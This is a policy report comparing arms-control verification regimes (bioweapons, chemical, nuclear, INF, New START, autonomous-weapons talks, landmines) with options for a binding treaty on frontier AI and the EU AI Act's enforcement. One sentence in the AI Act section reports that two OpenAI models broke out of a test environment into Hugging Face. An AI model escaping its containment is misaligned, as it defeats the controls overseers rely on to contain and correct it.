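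Other governments were slow to find out about the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the Americans could not prove otherwise. Better evidence came in October 1989, when the director of a weapons laboratory defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as 15 times to end the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about it, denied that it existed.

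Boris Yeltsin admitted the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992, and Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors. Russian negotiators then stalled over the terms until the talks ended in 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to foreign visitors when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

Inspectors with a right to visit would probably have noticed a programme of that size. But the Soviet Union would not have let them in, so the realistic choice in 1972 was between this treaty and none. CBW Events credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as commentators had feared. This claim is hard to test because nobody knows which states would otherwise have built them.

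Governments tried to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. After six and a half years of talks, the chair produced a 218-page draft protocol that combined declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it in July 2001, and its negotiator, Donald Mahley, explained why in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

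- Thousands or even tens of thousands of American facilities could be relevant, and their number and locations kept changing, so no list of them would stay complete.
- Inspectors could visit only a sample of the facilities on an already arbitrary list. Most visits would take place in countries that were unlikely to be cheating.
- Visits could expose commercial secrets and work on defences against biological attack. Even a plant's layout or capacity could help a competitor.

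Mahley contrasted this with chemical weapons, whose ingredients are toxic and corrosive and can be made economically only in a limited number of recognisable plants. If a plant of that kind turned up, the failure to declare it would itself be suspicious.

The protocol's defenders argued only that declarations, visits and the threat of an investigation would make any government planning a secret programme less sure of hiding it. Mahley asserted in his statement that the protocol would deter very little, but otherwise did not really answer this argument. American opposition may not have been the only obstacle, since some other delegations wanted the protocol to dissolve existing export controls, which the United States and its allies would have refused.

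The Parties returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the wording of its report. The last session runs from 7 to 11 December, and a single objection can block the result. Among the points still in dispute is whether any verification arrangements could be legally binding, which the United States has questioned. Russia and Iran have objected to other parts of the report.

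Even a full agreement in December would not create inspectors. The draft would set up a scientific advisory mechanism, a mechanism for international co-operation, and a further working group whose topics would include verification. More than fifty years after the treaty took effect, its Parties are still working out how to negotiate an inspection system.

### Chemical weapons: lists, inspectors and company law

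Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted use, in types and quantities that fit that use. Chlorine, for example, is not on any of the treaty's lists of chemicals, but a chlorine bomb is still illegal.

The lists, called schedules, determine what governments must declare each year and which plants inspectors visit.

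- Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no civilian use, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. A state may hold at most one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research or protection.
- Schedule 2 contains chemicals with modest commercial uses. One example is thiodiglycol, which goes into inks and can also make mustard gas. Inspectors must give 48 hours' notice of a visit.
- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics. A plant falls under the declaration duty above 30 tonnes a year and becomes open to inspection above 200.

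Inspectors also visit plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because some could switch to making chemical weapons. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), planned 200 industrial inspections a year for 2024 and 2025, 130 of them at these plants.

The Parties can update the thresholds. After Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the Parties added that family of chemicals to Schedule 1. The change took effect in June 2020 without new ratifications. The general ban had covered Novichoks all along, but governments now had to declare them.

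Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each Party to make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do anything the treaty forbids states to do. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes how companies, universities and government bodies submit their figures to the government, which passes them to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. The inspectorate also tracks who has filed, as in the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), so a late declaration is easy to spot. The AI Convention, by comparison, lets each Party choose whether to apply the treaty's main duties to private companies.

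The Chemical Weapons Convention has a very good record on destruction. States declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for student delegates, and inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. The United States finished last, in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. The delay was public, and the other Parties accepted extra reporting instead of punishing the United States.

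That total covers only what states declared. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but it kept some weapons and continued to use sarin and chlorine. The OPCW's *Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) refers to "numerous gaps, discrepancies, and inconsistencies" that its staff found in Syria's declaration over 11 years. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but inspectors reached many undeclared sites only after the Assad government fell in December 2024. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that the new authorities have since destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs. The inspectors correctly identified problems in Syria's declaration, but this did not stop the attacks.

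### The inspection that nobody has requested

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, routine inspections cover declared plants. For undeclared plants, one Party can demand a challenge inspection of another. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours of the request. The accused state must let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

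The accused state may protect unrelated secrets through "managed access". It can remove papers, cover equipment, switch off computers, or limit inspectors to rooms they pick at random. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding chemical weapons. Congress has nonetheless given the US president the power to refuse an inspection.

By July 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The organisation trains for one every year. Governments have instead asked it for missions with looser mandates, for example in Syria, Ukraine and Britain.

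Syria was the obvious test of challenge inspections. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites linked to Syria's weapons programme. One was a research centre that OPCW inspectors had visited the previous year without finding a breach. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three governments should have demanded an inspection instead. They would have had little to lose, but an inspection might not have achieved much, since an OPCW team already in Syria that month waited a week to reach Douma.

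Governments probably have several reasons for never using the procedure. An inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser and help clear the accused, and an accuser may have to reveal its intelligence sources. The accused state could also demand an inspection in return. The procedure may still deter some cheating, since a government cannot be certain that nobody will ever use it, but nobody can measure that effect without inspections.

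Inspection also depends on money. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid, and that its new head warned of a "precarious situation". Work on destroying Syria's remaining munitions may have to pause. A large contributor can weaken the inspectorate by paying late, without giving the 90 days' notice and stated reason that the withdrawal clause requires.

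### Missiles and warheads: counting what exists

The rules in the two American-Russian treaties do not depend on a weapon's purpose. The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, whatever warhead they carried, so inspectors only had to identify and count objects. By June 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, while inspectors from the other side watched.

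Each side could also inspect the other's declared sites at short notice, 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year by the end, for a total of up to 185 inspections over 13 years. Each side also kept inspectors permanently at the gate of one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage. American inspectors could X-ray canisters leaving the factory to check that they did not hold SS-20s.

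Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and it later dated the first tests to 2008. Russia denied this. The United States withdrew in August 2019 after giving the required six months' notice. The suspected violations began after inspections ended, though continued inspections might not have prevented them, since inspectors had a right to visit only declared sites.

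Sceptics of arms control, such as the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, argue that Washington is usually reluctant to act on cheating and keeps to agreements long after opponents have stopped. The five years between the accusation and the withdrawal support this argument, although American officials did try to persuade Russia to return to compliance during that time, and leaving earlier would have freed Russia to deploy the missile openly. Still, the episode shows that catching a breach is of limited use when the only remedy is to end the treaty.

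New START, in force from 2011, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Satellite images can be used to count silos, but they don't show how many warheads a missile carries. Inspectors therefore chose one missile at a base, and the hosts opened its nose section with the warheads covered, so the inspectors could count them while learning little about their design. The two sides carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about movements and other changes.

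Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, and the Biden administration agreed to the full term in 2021. According to *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the American defence think tank CSBA, the administration attached no conditions, although some experts had wanted a shorter extension tied to new talks. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. New START contains no right of suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. Both governments said they would still stay within the treaty's limits.

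New START expired on 5 February 2026. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the United States turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits while the two sides worked on a new framework. In the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) described a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. That period has passed without formal negotiations. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but set no limits on weapons and no timetable.

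Koremenos's model of flexible treaties relies on an expiry date to bring states back to negotiations. New START had an expiry date, and its end left the two largest nuclear arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in decades. An expiry date helps only if both governments still want a treaty when it arrives. The American government now wants a treaty that includes China, which has a much smaller arsenal and little reason to accept limits alongside the United States and Russia.

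### Nuclear safeguards and North Korea's exit

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans every Party from having nuclear weapons except the five that had tested one before 1967. Those five promised to negotiate disarmament, but that promise has proved hard to enforce. The other Parties must each sign an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covering all their civilian nuclear material.

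International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards work like an audit. A state declares its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors measure samples, seal containers and install cameras. They look for missing amounts large enough to make a bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. All declared material should remain under monitoring unless the state formally withdraws it for a use such as submarine fuel.

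An audit reveals little about nuclear material that was never recorded. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at the same complex that the IAEA had regularly inspected. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must also declare research and equipment that involve no nuclear material, such as workshops that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for traces of enriched uranium. As in the chemical treaty, the state may use managed access to protect commercial and other sensitive information.

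The Additional Protocol is optional. About 140 states have brought one into force, but countries of concern can decline or drop it. Iran applied its protocol provisionally from 2003 until 2006 and again from 2016 until 2021, and stopped both times when relations with the West deteriorated.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and delayed its inspection agreement until 1992. Within months, IAEA measurements suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993, the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites. In March, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before the three-month notice period ended, and then froze its plutonium programme in return for energy aid.

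That deal collapsed in late 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it declared its withdrawal effective at once, arguing that only one day remained of the notice it gave in 1993. The other Parties never agreed on whether this was lawful. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions a few days later.

Safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty detected North Korea's cheating early, but then failed because North Korea could leave the treaty and keep everything it had built or produced as a member, including the plutonium. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before withdrawing, and encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand it back if a buyer leaves. No government has yet tested whether a departing state would comply with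 such a demand.

States still rarely withdraw from the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but withdrawal has become more common elsewhere. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, all of which border Russia, left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines in 2025 and 2026. The treaty's exit clause is stricter than those of the others because a withdrawal cannot take effect while the state is at war. The five states left while still at peace. Ukraine, which was already at war, announced a "suspension", which the treaty does not provide for.

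### How much openness a state can afford

Arms races are expensive, and most rivals would save money by agreeing to limits, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) argues that this is because an agreement needs monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state.

In simplified form, let *t* be how much a state reveals. Its rival needs *t* to be at least *a* to be confident of noticing cheating in time. The state can risk revealing at most *s*, because above that level the rival could use the information to plan an attack. An agreement is possible only if some *t* satisfies *a* ≤ *t* ≤ *s*. If *a* is greater than *s*, no agreement is possible, even when limits would leave both sides better off.

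Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three cases: Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein had largely given up his banned weapons but obstructed inspectors, who also saw a good deal of his security apparatus. He had some reason to fear inspections, because American intelligence agencies had used them to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, as US officials acknowledged in 1999.

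In 1955 the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal for mutual reconnaissance flights as a form of spying. It had few bombers and missiles, and keeping their locations secret helped protect them. By the early 1970s satellites could photograph both countries' silos, and submarines could hide a large part of each arsenal. Disclosing numbers then revealed much less, and the two countries signed their first agreements to limit missiles in 1972.

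The argument also explains treaty provisions that might look like weaknesses. Managed access and the covers on New START warheads reduce what inspectors learn by accident, while still letting them check the fact that matters for compliance. In terms of the inequality, they allow more verification for the same danger.

New START's end is a harder case. Russia and the United States had inspected each other's bases for nine years without apparent harm. When Vladimir Putin suspended the treaty in 2023, he complained that the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases while also asking to inspect them. His complaint matches the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe almost exactly, but it may have been a pretext, since Russia had political reasons to punish Washington for arming Ukraine. Their theory also does not cover every obstacle to agreement. Britain and the Soviet Union could have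 accepted the same inspectors and still disagreed about the size of each other's forces.

Vaynman has since added domestic politics to the account. In her book, introduced in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, she argues that uncertainty created by political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreements between rivals possible. The INF Treaty seems to be an example. Soviet governments had resisted intrusive inspection for decades, but Gorbachev accepted it within three years of taking power.

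### What carries over to AI

A treaty limiting frontier AI models could regulate computing hardware, training runs, or the finished model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). Arms control treaties offer useful precedents for regulating hardware and training runs, but very few for weights.

| Feature | Hardware | Training runs | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects (INF, New START) | Possible, since chips are physical | Only indirectly, through the chips they use | No, since copies are free |
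| Declarations above a threshold (chemical treaty) | Yes | Yes, by amount of computation | Weak, since a file is easy to hide |
| Verified destruction (INF, chemical treaty) | Yes | Not applicable | Almost impossible |
| Managed access | Yes | Yes, with effort | Dangerous, since seeing the weights can mean having them |
| Company duties in national law (chemical treaty) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Advanced AI chips come from a small number of factories, so monitors could count them as they leave, as American inspectors did with missiles at Votkinsk. But there are millions of chips, compared with a few hundred missiles, and a chip used to train a dangerous model looks the same as one used to forecast the weather. Chip counts would show how much computing capacity a country had, but a treaty would still have to give monitors a way to learn how the country was using it.

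Mahley's comparison of chemical and biological inspection is also useful for AI training. Chemical inspection works because the relevant plants are few and recognisable. The largest training runs are similar, since they need big data centres whose heavy electricity use is easy to see. Adapting a finished model takes only a few machines, so it is more like biology, where there are thousands of possible sites that constantly change. A treaty modelled on the chemical one could therefore cover the creation of frontier models much better than their later modification. That advantage would shrink if developers learned to split a large run among many small sites. A threshold would also go out of date as training methods improved, so the Parties would need something like the chemical treaty's quick procedure for revising its lists.

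Model weights are the hardest object to control. An inspector can confirm that a missile has been crushed, but cannot prove that no copy of a deleted file survives on a drive in another building. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe is also sharper for weights, because an inspector with full access to them could leave with the model, which is not a risk when inspectors count covered warheads. Governments would tolerate very little openness about weights, even though they would need a lot of it to be confident of compliance.

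*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains that technologies with both civilian and military uses are easier to limit when outsiders can tell the two uses apart, because the limits then need less monitoring. They are also easier to limit when they are not widely used in the rest of the economy and the armed forces, because inspection then exposes fewer unrelated secrets. AI meets neither condition well, and biotechnology, where talks on a verification protocol failed, is perhaps the closest parallel. Frontier training is easier to limit than AI in general, because only a few developers do it and at a scale that is hard to conceal.

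Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires each Party to implement the treaty through its own laws, is the easiest feature to copy. Because it relies on legislation, it works for any technology, and almost every state has accepted it. An AI treaty could require each Party to pass a law that makes developers report large training runs and penalises those that do not. Other Parties could read that law even if they could not inspect the data centres.

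The usual exit clause, which requires three months' notice, would be much riskier for AI. A large training run can take up to about three months, so a government could give notice and finish a banned model soon after the notice expired. It could also train a model within the limits, learn from it, and then leave. Suppliers can ask for a reactor back when a state leaves a nuclear treaty, but a state that left an AI treaty would keep its own model weights and any that other members had shared with it.

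## The talks on autonomous weapons and the rule of consensus

The only multilateral negotiation on military AI takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty sets general rules, and its five protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary bombs. Because the AI Convention excludes national defence, governments that want binding limits on AI weapons have taken the question to the CCW. Its 128 Parties include the United States, Russia, China and India. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

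Governments held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a group of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the CCW's 2021 review conference, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel were among the states that opposed any binding limits, Fortune (2021) reported, and the conference agreed only to keep talking. In 2023 the Parties gave the group a clearer mandate, which the UN (2025) reprinted. The group was to formulate the elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", so governments could spend three years on a text without deciding whether it would be binding.

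A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so the United States or Russia could let the others adopt one and decline to join. Both countries still have reasons to block it. A ban that a hundred states accept can make allies reluctant to buy or host a weapon, and over many years it can contribute to customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

### What the text kept and lost

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced a draft known as the "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it between sessions. By September 2025, 42 states considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings.

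The definition was the talks' biggest success. The December 2025 version of the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening "in the execution of these tasks". A drone that searches an area and attacks whatever it classifies as a tank fits this definition, but one that waits for a soldier to approve each strike probably does not, even if the soldier approves a strike every few seconds.

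Governments also had to decide whether the definition covers weapons whose limits a human sets in advance. The December text already covered weapons whose operator sets the parameters of the target. According to the UN transcript of the closing stage of the September talks, the chair added that choosing a category of targets does not take a weapon outside the definition if the system itself picks the objects within that category. Without that reading, an army could have avoided the definition by entering "tanks" as the target category before launch.

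The final report is firmer on the principle of human control than on its details. Human Rights Watch (2026) credits it with affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But Russia and the United States insisted on changes that removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethics. The draft had also covered all international law, while the final report covers only international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Human rights law still applies to these weapons, but the group's text no longer invokes it.

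*美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Chinese state news agency report, relays the Washington Post's account of the last day. In a closed session, with UN cameras off and civil society excluded, the United States and Russia each had about ten lawyers working on the text, nearly twice as many people as other delegations. Smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. The deletions included a requirement that a human review targets identified by an AI system before a strike. Both the Post and Human Rights Watch relied on people close to the talks, but Austria also complained publicly that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

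The lost words would have been easier to enforce, because an outsider could ask an army for test results that show how reliably a drone tells a tank from a tractor. It is much harder to prove that "control and judgment" were missing, especially if each army defines those terms for itself, as Russia wants.

The American position at first seems odd, because a 2023 Pentagon directive already contained requirements similar to several of the deleted ones. But a government can rewrite its own directive, unlike a treaty, without consulting anyone. President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026, and the new version had still not been published in late September.

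### A ban or a reminder

The report restricts autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. That law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so the restriction adds little beyond clarity. Supporters of this approach, including the United States, want governments to spell out how existing rules apply to these weapons.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposes new rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and limit the rest to "military objectives by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature, while a bridge or a lorry becomes one only because of how an army uses it.

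An attack near Bakhmut, in Ukraine, illustrates the difference. The Asser Institute's *[Op-ed] “AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) reports that about two years ago a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants there. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. If Ukraine had accepted the Red Cross's ban, his statement would be strong evidence of a breach. Under existing law, a complainant would have to show something more, for example that civilians were in the area and the drones could not distinguish them from combatants. The dead were combatants, so the attack may well have been lawful.

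León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the institute, argues that the current proposals also leave open who is accountable when no human is in control. In den Bosch pointed to the report's measures on responsibility, but they are not binding.

### Who wanted what

A week after the group finished, the Parties met to prepare for the November review conference. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of one session, records what governments wanted to happen next and why.

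| Government | Next step it wanted | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiations on a protocol | Differing national interpretations could undermine the law |
| South Africa | A negotiating mandate inside the CCW | More than a decade of talks had prepared the ground, and rival forums would deepen divisions |
| Switzerland | Negotiations on a binding instrument, perhaps with non-binding parts | More discussion would not match the urgency |
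| France | A new mandate, possibly to negotiate | Experts still had gaps to fill, such as legal reviews of modified weapons |
| India | Time for structured deliberation | Rules should not hinder research or stigmatise the technology, and states face different threats |
| United States | Several years of expert work, with voluntary exchanges of practice | The group had run out of time on how existing law applies |
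| Russia | A forum for discussion | Existing law is enough, and these weapons can reduce harm |

China asked only for a mutually acceptable mandate. Panama, which wanted a protocol, suggested cutting the meetings to five days a year if the group was going to repeat itself.

The UN General Assembly has no such veto. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to move to negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The United States had supported earlier resolutions, including one the full Assembly passed by 166 votes to 3 in December 2024. These resolutions do not bind states, but they require governments to take a public position.

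### The review conference of November 2026

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador responsible for autonomous weapons at the conference, had proposed negotiating a protocol, with a draft due by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted the draft a year earlier. During the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

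As Løvold recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the proposal shrank in stages.

1. On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda.
2. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". New rules would come only "where necessary".
3. On Friday afternoon, a "framework protocol" appeared. Nobody seemed to know what that meant.
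4. During the night, this became an ordinary protocol. The next version was an instrument that mixed binding and non-binding provisions but was presumed to be a protocol, and the one after that dropped the presumption.
5. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
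6. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the bargaining took place behind closed doors, so the hour-by-hour account depends on people in the room. It is undisputed that the group will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that the Parties will decide afterwards whether it will be legally binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributes the softer text to Russia's opposition, while JURIST blames both Russia and the United States. Under consensus, one objection is enough to block a proposal, so a second sceptical government can stay quiet while the first objects, and outsiders cannot easily tell how hard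 the second would have fought.

### How far consensus is to blame

The CCW can produce precise rules. In 1995 its Parties agreed to a protocol banning laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all later accepted it. But few armies thought they needed blinding lasers, whereas Russia and Ukraine already rely heavily on drones and are adding autonomy to them. Consensus lets the government with the most to lose from a rule decide how strong it is. The newest CCW protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

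Panama raised a possible way around the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of the Parties (at least 18) can call a conference on a new protocol. However, that conference must adopt the protocol in the same manner as the CCW itself, which governments adopted by consensus.

The best argument for consensus is that it kept the United States and Russia in the talks. Both have now accepted a definition of autonomous weapons and the principle that compliance requires human control and judgment. Other governments can quote both back to them, although the report is not binding. For this reason, South Africa and South Korea warned against splitting the talks. If the group produces a protocol in 2028, 20 states will still have to accept it before it takes effect, and the CCW has no inspectors or court to enforce it.

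### The Mine Ban Treaty

Governments have taken negotiations outside the CCW before. In 1996 its Parties tightened the protocol on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada invited willing governments to return to Ottawa a year later and sign a ban. They negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes, and withdrew its proposals when the others refused. In December, 122 states signed.

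The Mine Ban Treaty imposes the kind of strict obligations that the Council of Europe's negotiators feared to include, and fewer states joined it as a result. It forbids Parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and it allows no reservations. Parties must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can request extensions for clearance. They must also report every year and make violations a crime under domestic law. The deadlines let other Parties identify when a state is in breach. Belarus, for example, missed its 2008 deadline for destroying stockpiles and finished in 2017. A majority of the Parties can also send a fact-finding mission to a state they suspect of a breach, without needing consensus.

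The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, though it may still have influenced some of them. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines after 1991, but in 2024 it agreed to supply them to Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty.

Russia's absence from the treaty mattered most after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines on a very large scale. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving the treaty, citing the increased threat from Russia and Belarus. By the end of February 2026 those four states and Finland had left, after the required six months' notice. They no longer have a treaty duty to the other Parties on mines laid from now on, except any under the CCW's weaker protocol. About 160 states remain bound.

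The withdrawals are a drawback of negotiating without the largest military powers. A state next to a rival that never joined gives up a weapon the rival keeps. A precise duty cannot be reinterpreted to allow the weapon, so if the threat grows and the state wants it back, it has to break the treaty or leave. A vaguer text might have kept Finland and Poland as Parties, but probably by letting them lay the mines.

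After the CCW talks on autonomous weapons failed in 2021, campaigners expected New Zealand or Austria to start talks elsewhere, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). Five years later, no government has convened a treaty conference outside the CCW. A government that did could probably get the Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people into a treaty, and each Party would then have a duty that others could cite against it. The states now fighting with these weapons would probably stay out, and states bordering Russia would have the same reason to refuse that they had for leaving the Mine Ban Treaty.

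Such a ban would also be harder to check than the ban on mines. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but a drone that requires a soldier's approval for each strike may need only a software update to strike without it, and it would look the same from outside. A treaty could require armies to log who approved each strike and to show the logs after a complaint, but few would hand over such records during a war.

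## What a binding treaty on frontier AI would have to say

No treaty yet contains a duty aimed at frontier models. The closest equivalent in binding law is a chapter of the EU's AI Act, which applies directly to companies. Drafters of a frontier treaty would probably start from that chapter, because of its content and because its first months of enforcement show what a regulator needs.

### The AI Act's rules for the largest models

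The Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication). A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding this threshold, and the Commission can add models that fall below it. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building such a model. They must then test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

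A code of practice turns these duties into steps. It covers risks such as loss of human control, help with making biological or chemical weapons, and models that can automate AI research. Most of the relevant companies have signed it, according to the European Commission, but its legal force is limited. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company may rely on the code to show that it complies, but only official technical standards would create a legal presumption of compliance, and none exists yet for these models. The Digital Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to every company. A developer that refuses to sign therefore still has to meet the Act's general duties, but not the code's detailed steps.

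The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model (Article 93). WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

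So far the Commission has mostly asked developers questions. It describes "technical compliance dialogues" with them as its first tool of choice, and its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November it was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recently had and whether any had affected the EU (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

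Detection is the weak point in enforcement. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU employ at least 160 people to supervise such models by 2030. According to an open letter that Uuk summarises, the most demanding duties also depend on what developers declare about themselves, including how much computation they used.

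Even so, when someone breaches the Act, it is clear who is responsible, and a regulator can decide the case and impose a penalty. A treaty could require governments to impose the same duties on their own developers, but it would also need a way for one government to find out whether another had done so.

### What the AI Convention contributes

Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose models in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the EU. They excluded the AI Convention because it has no such rules. Its definition and its article on risk cover AI systems in general, and it does not mention loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions negotiated or signed the convention, but doing so gave them no duties aimed at these models.

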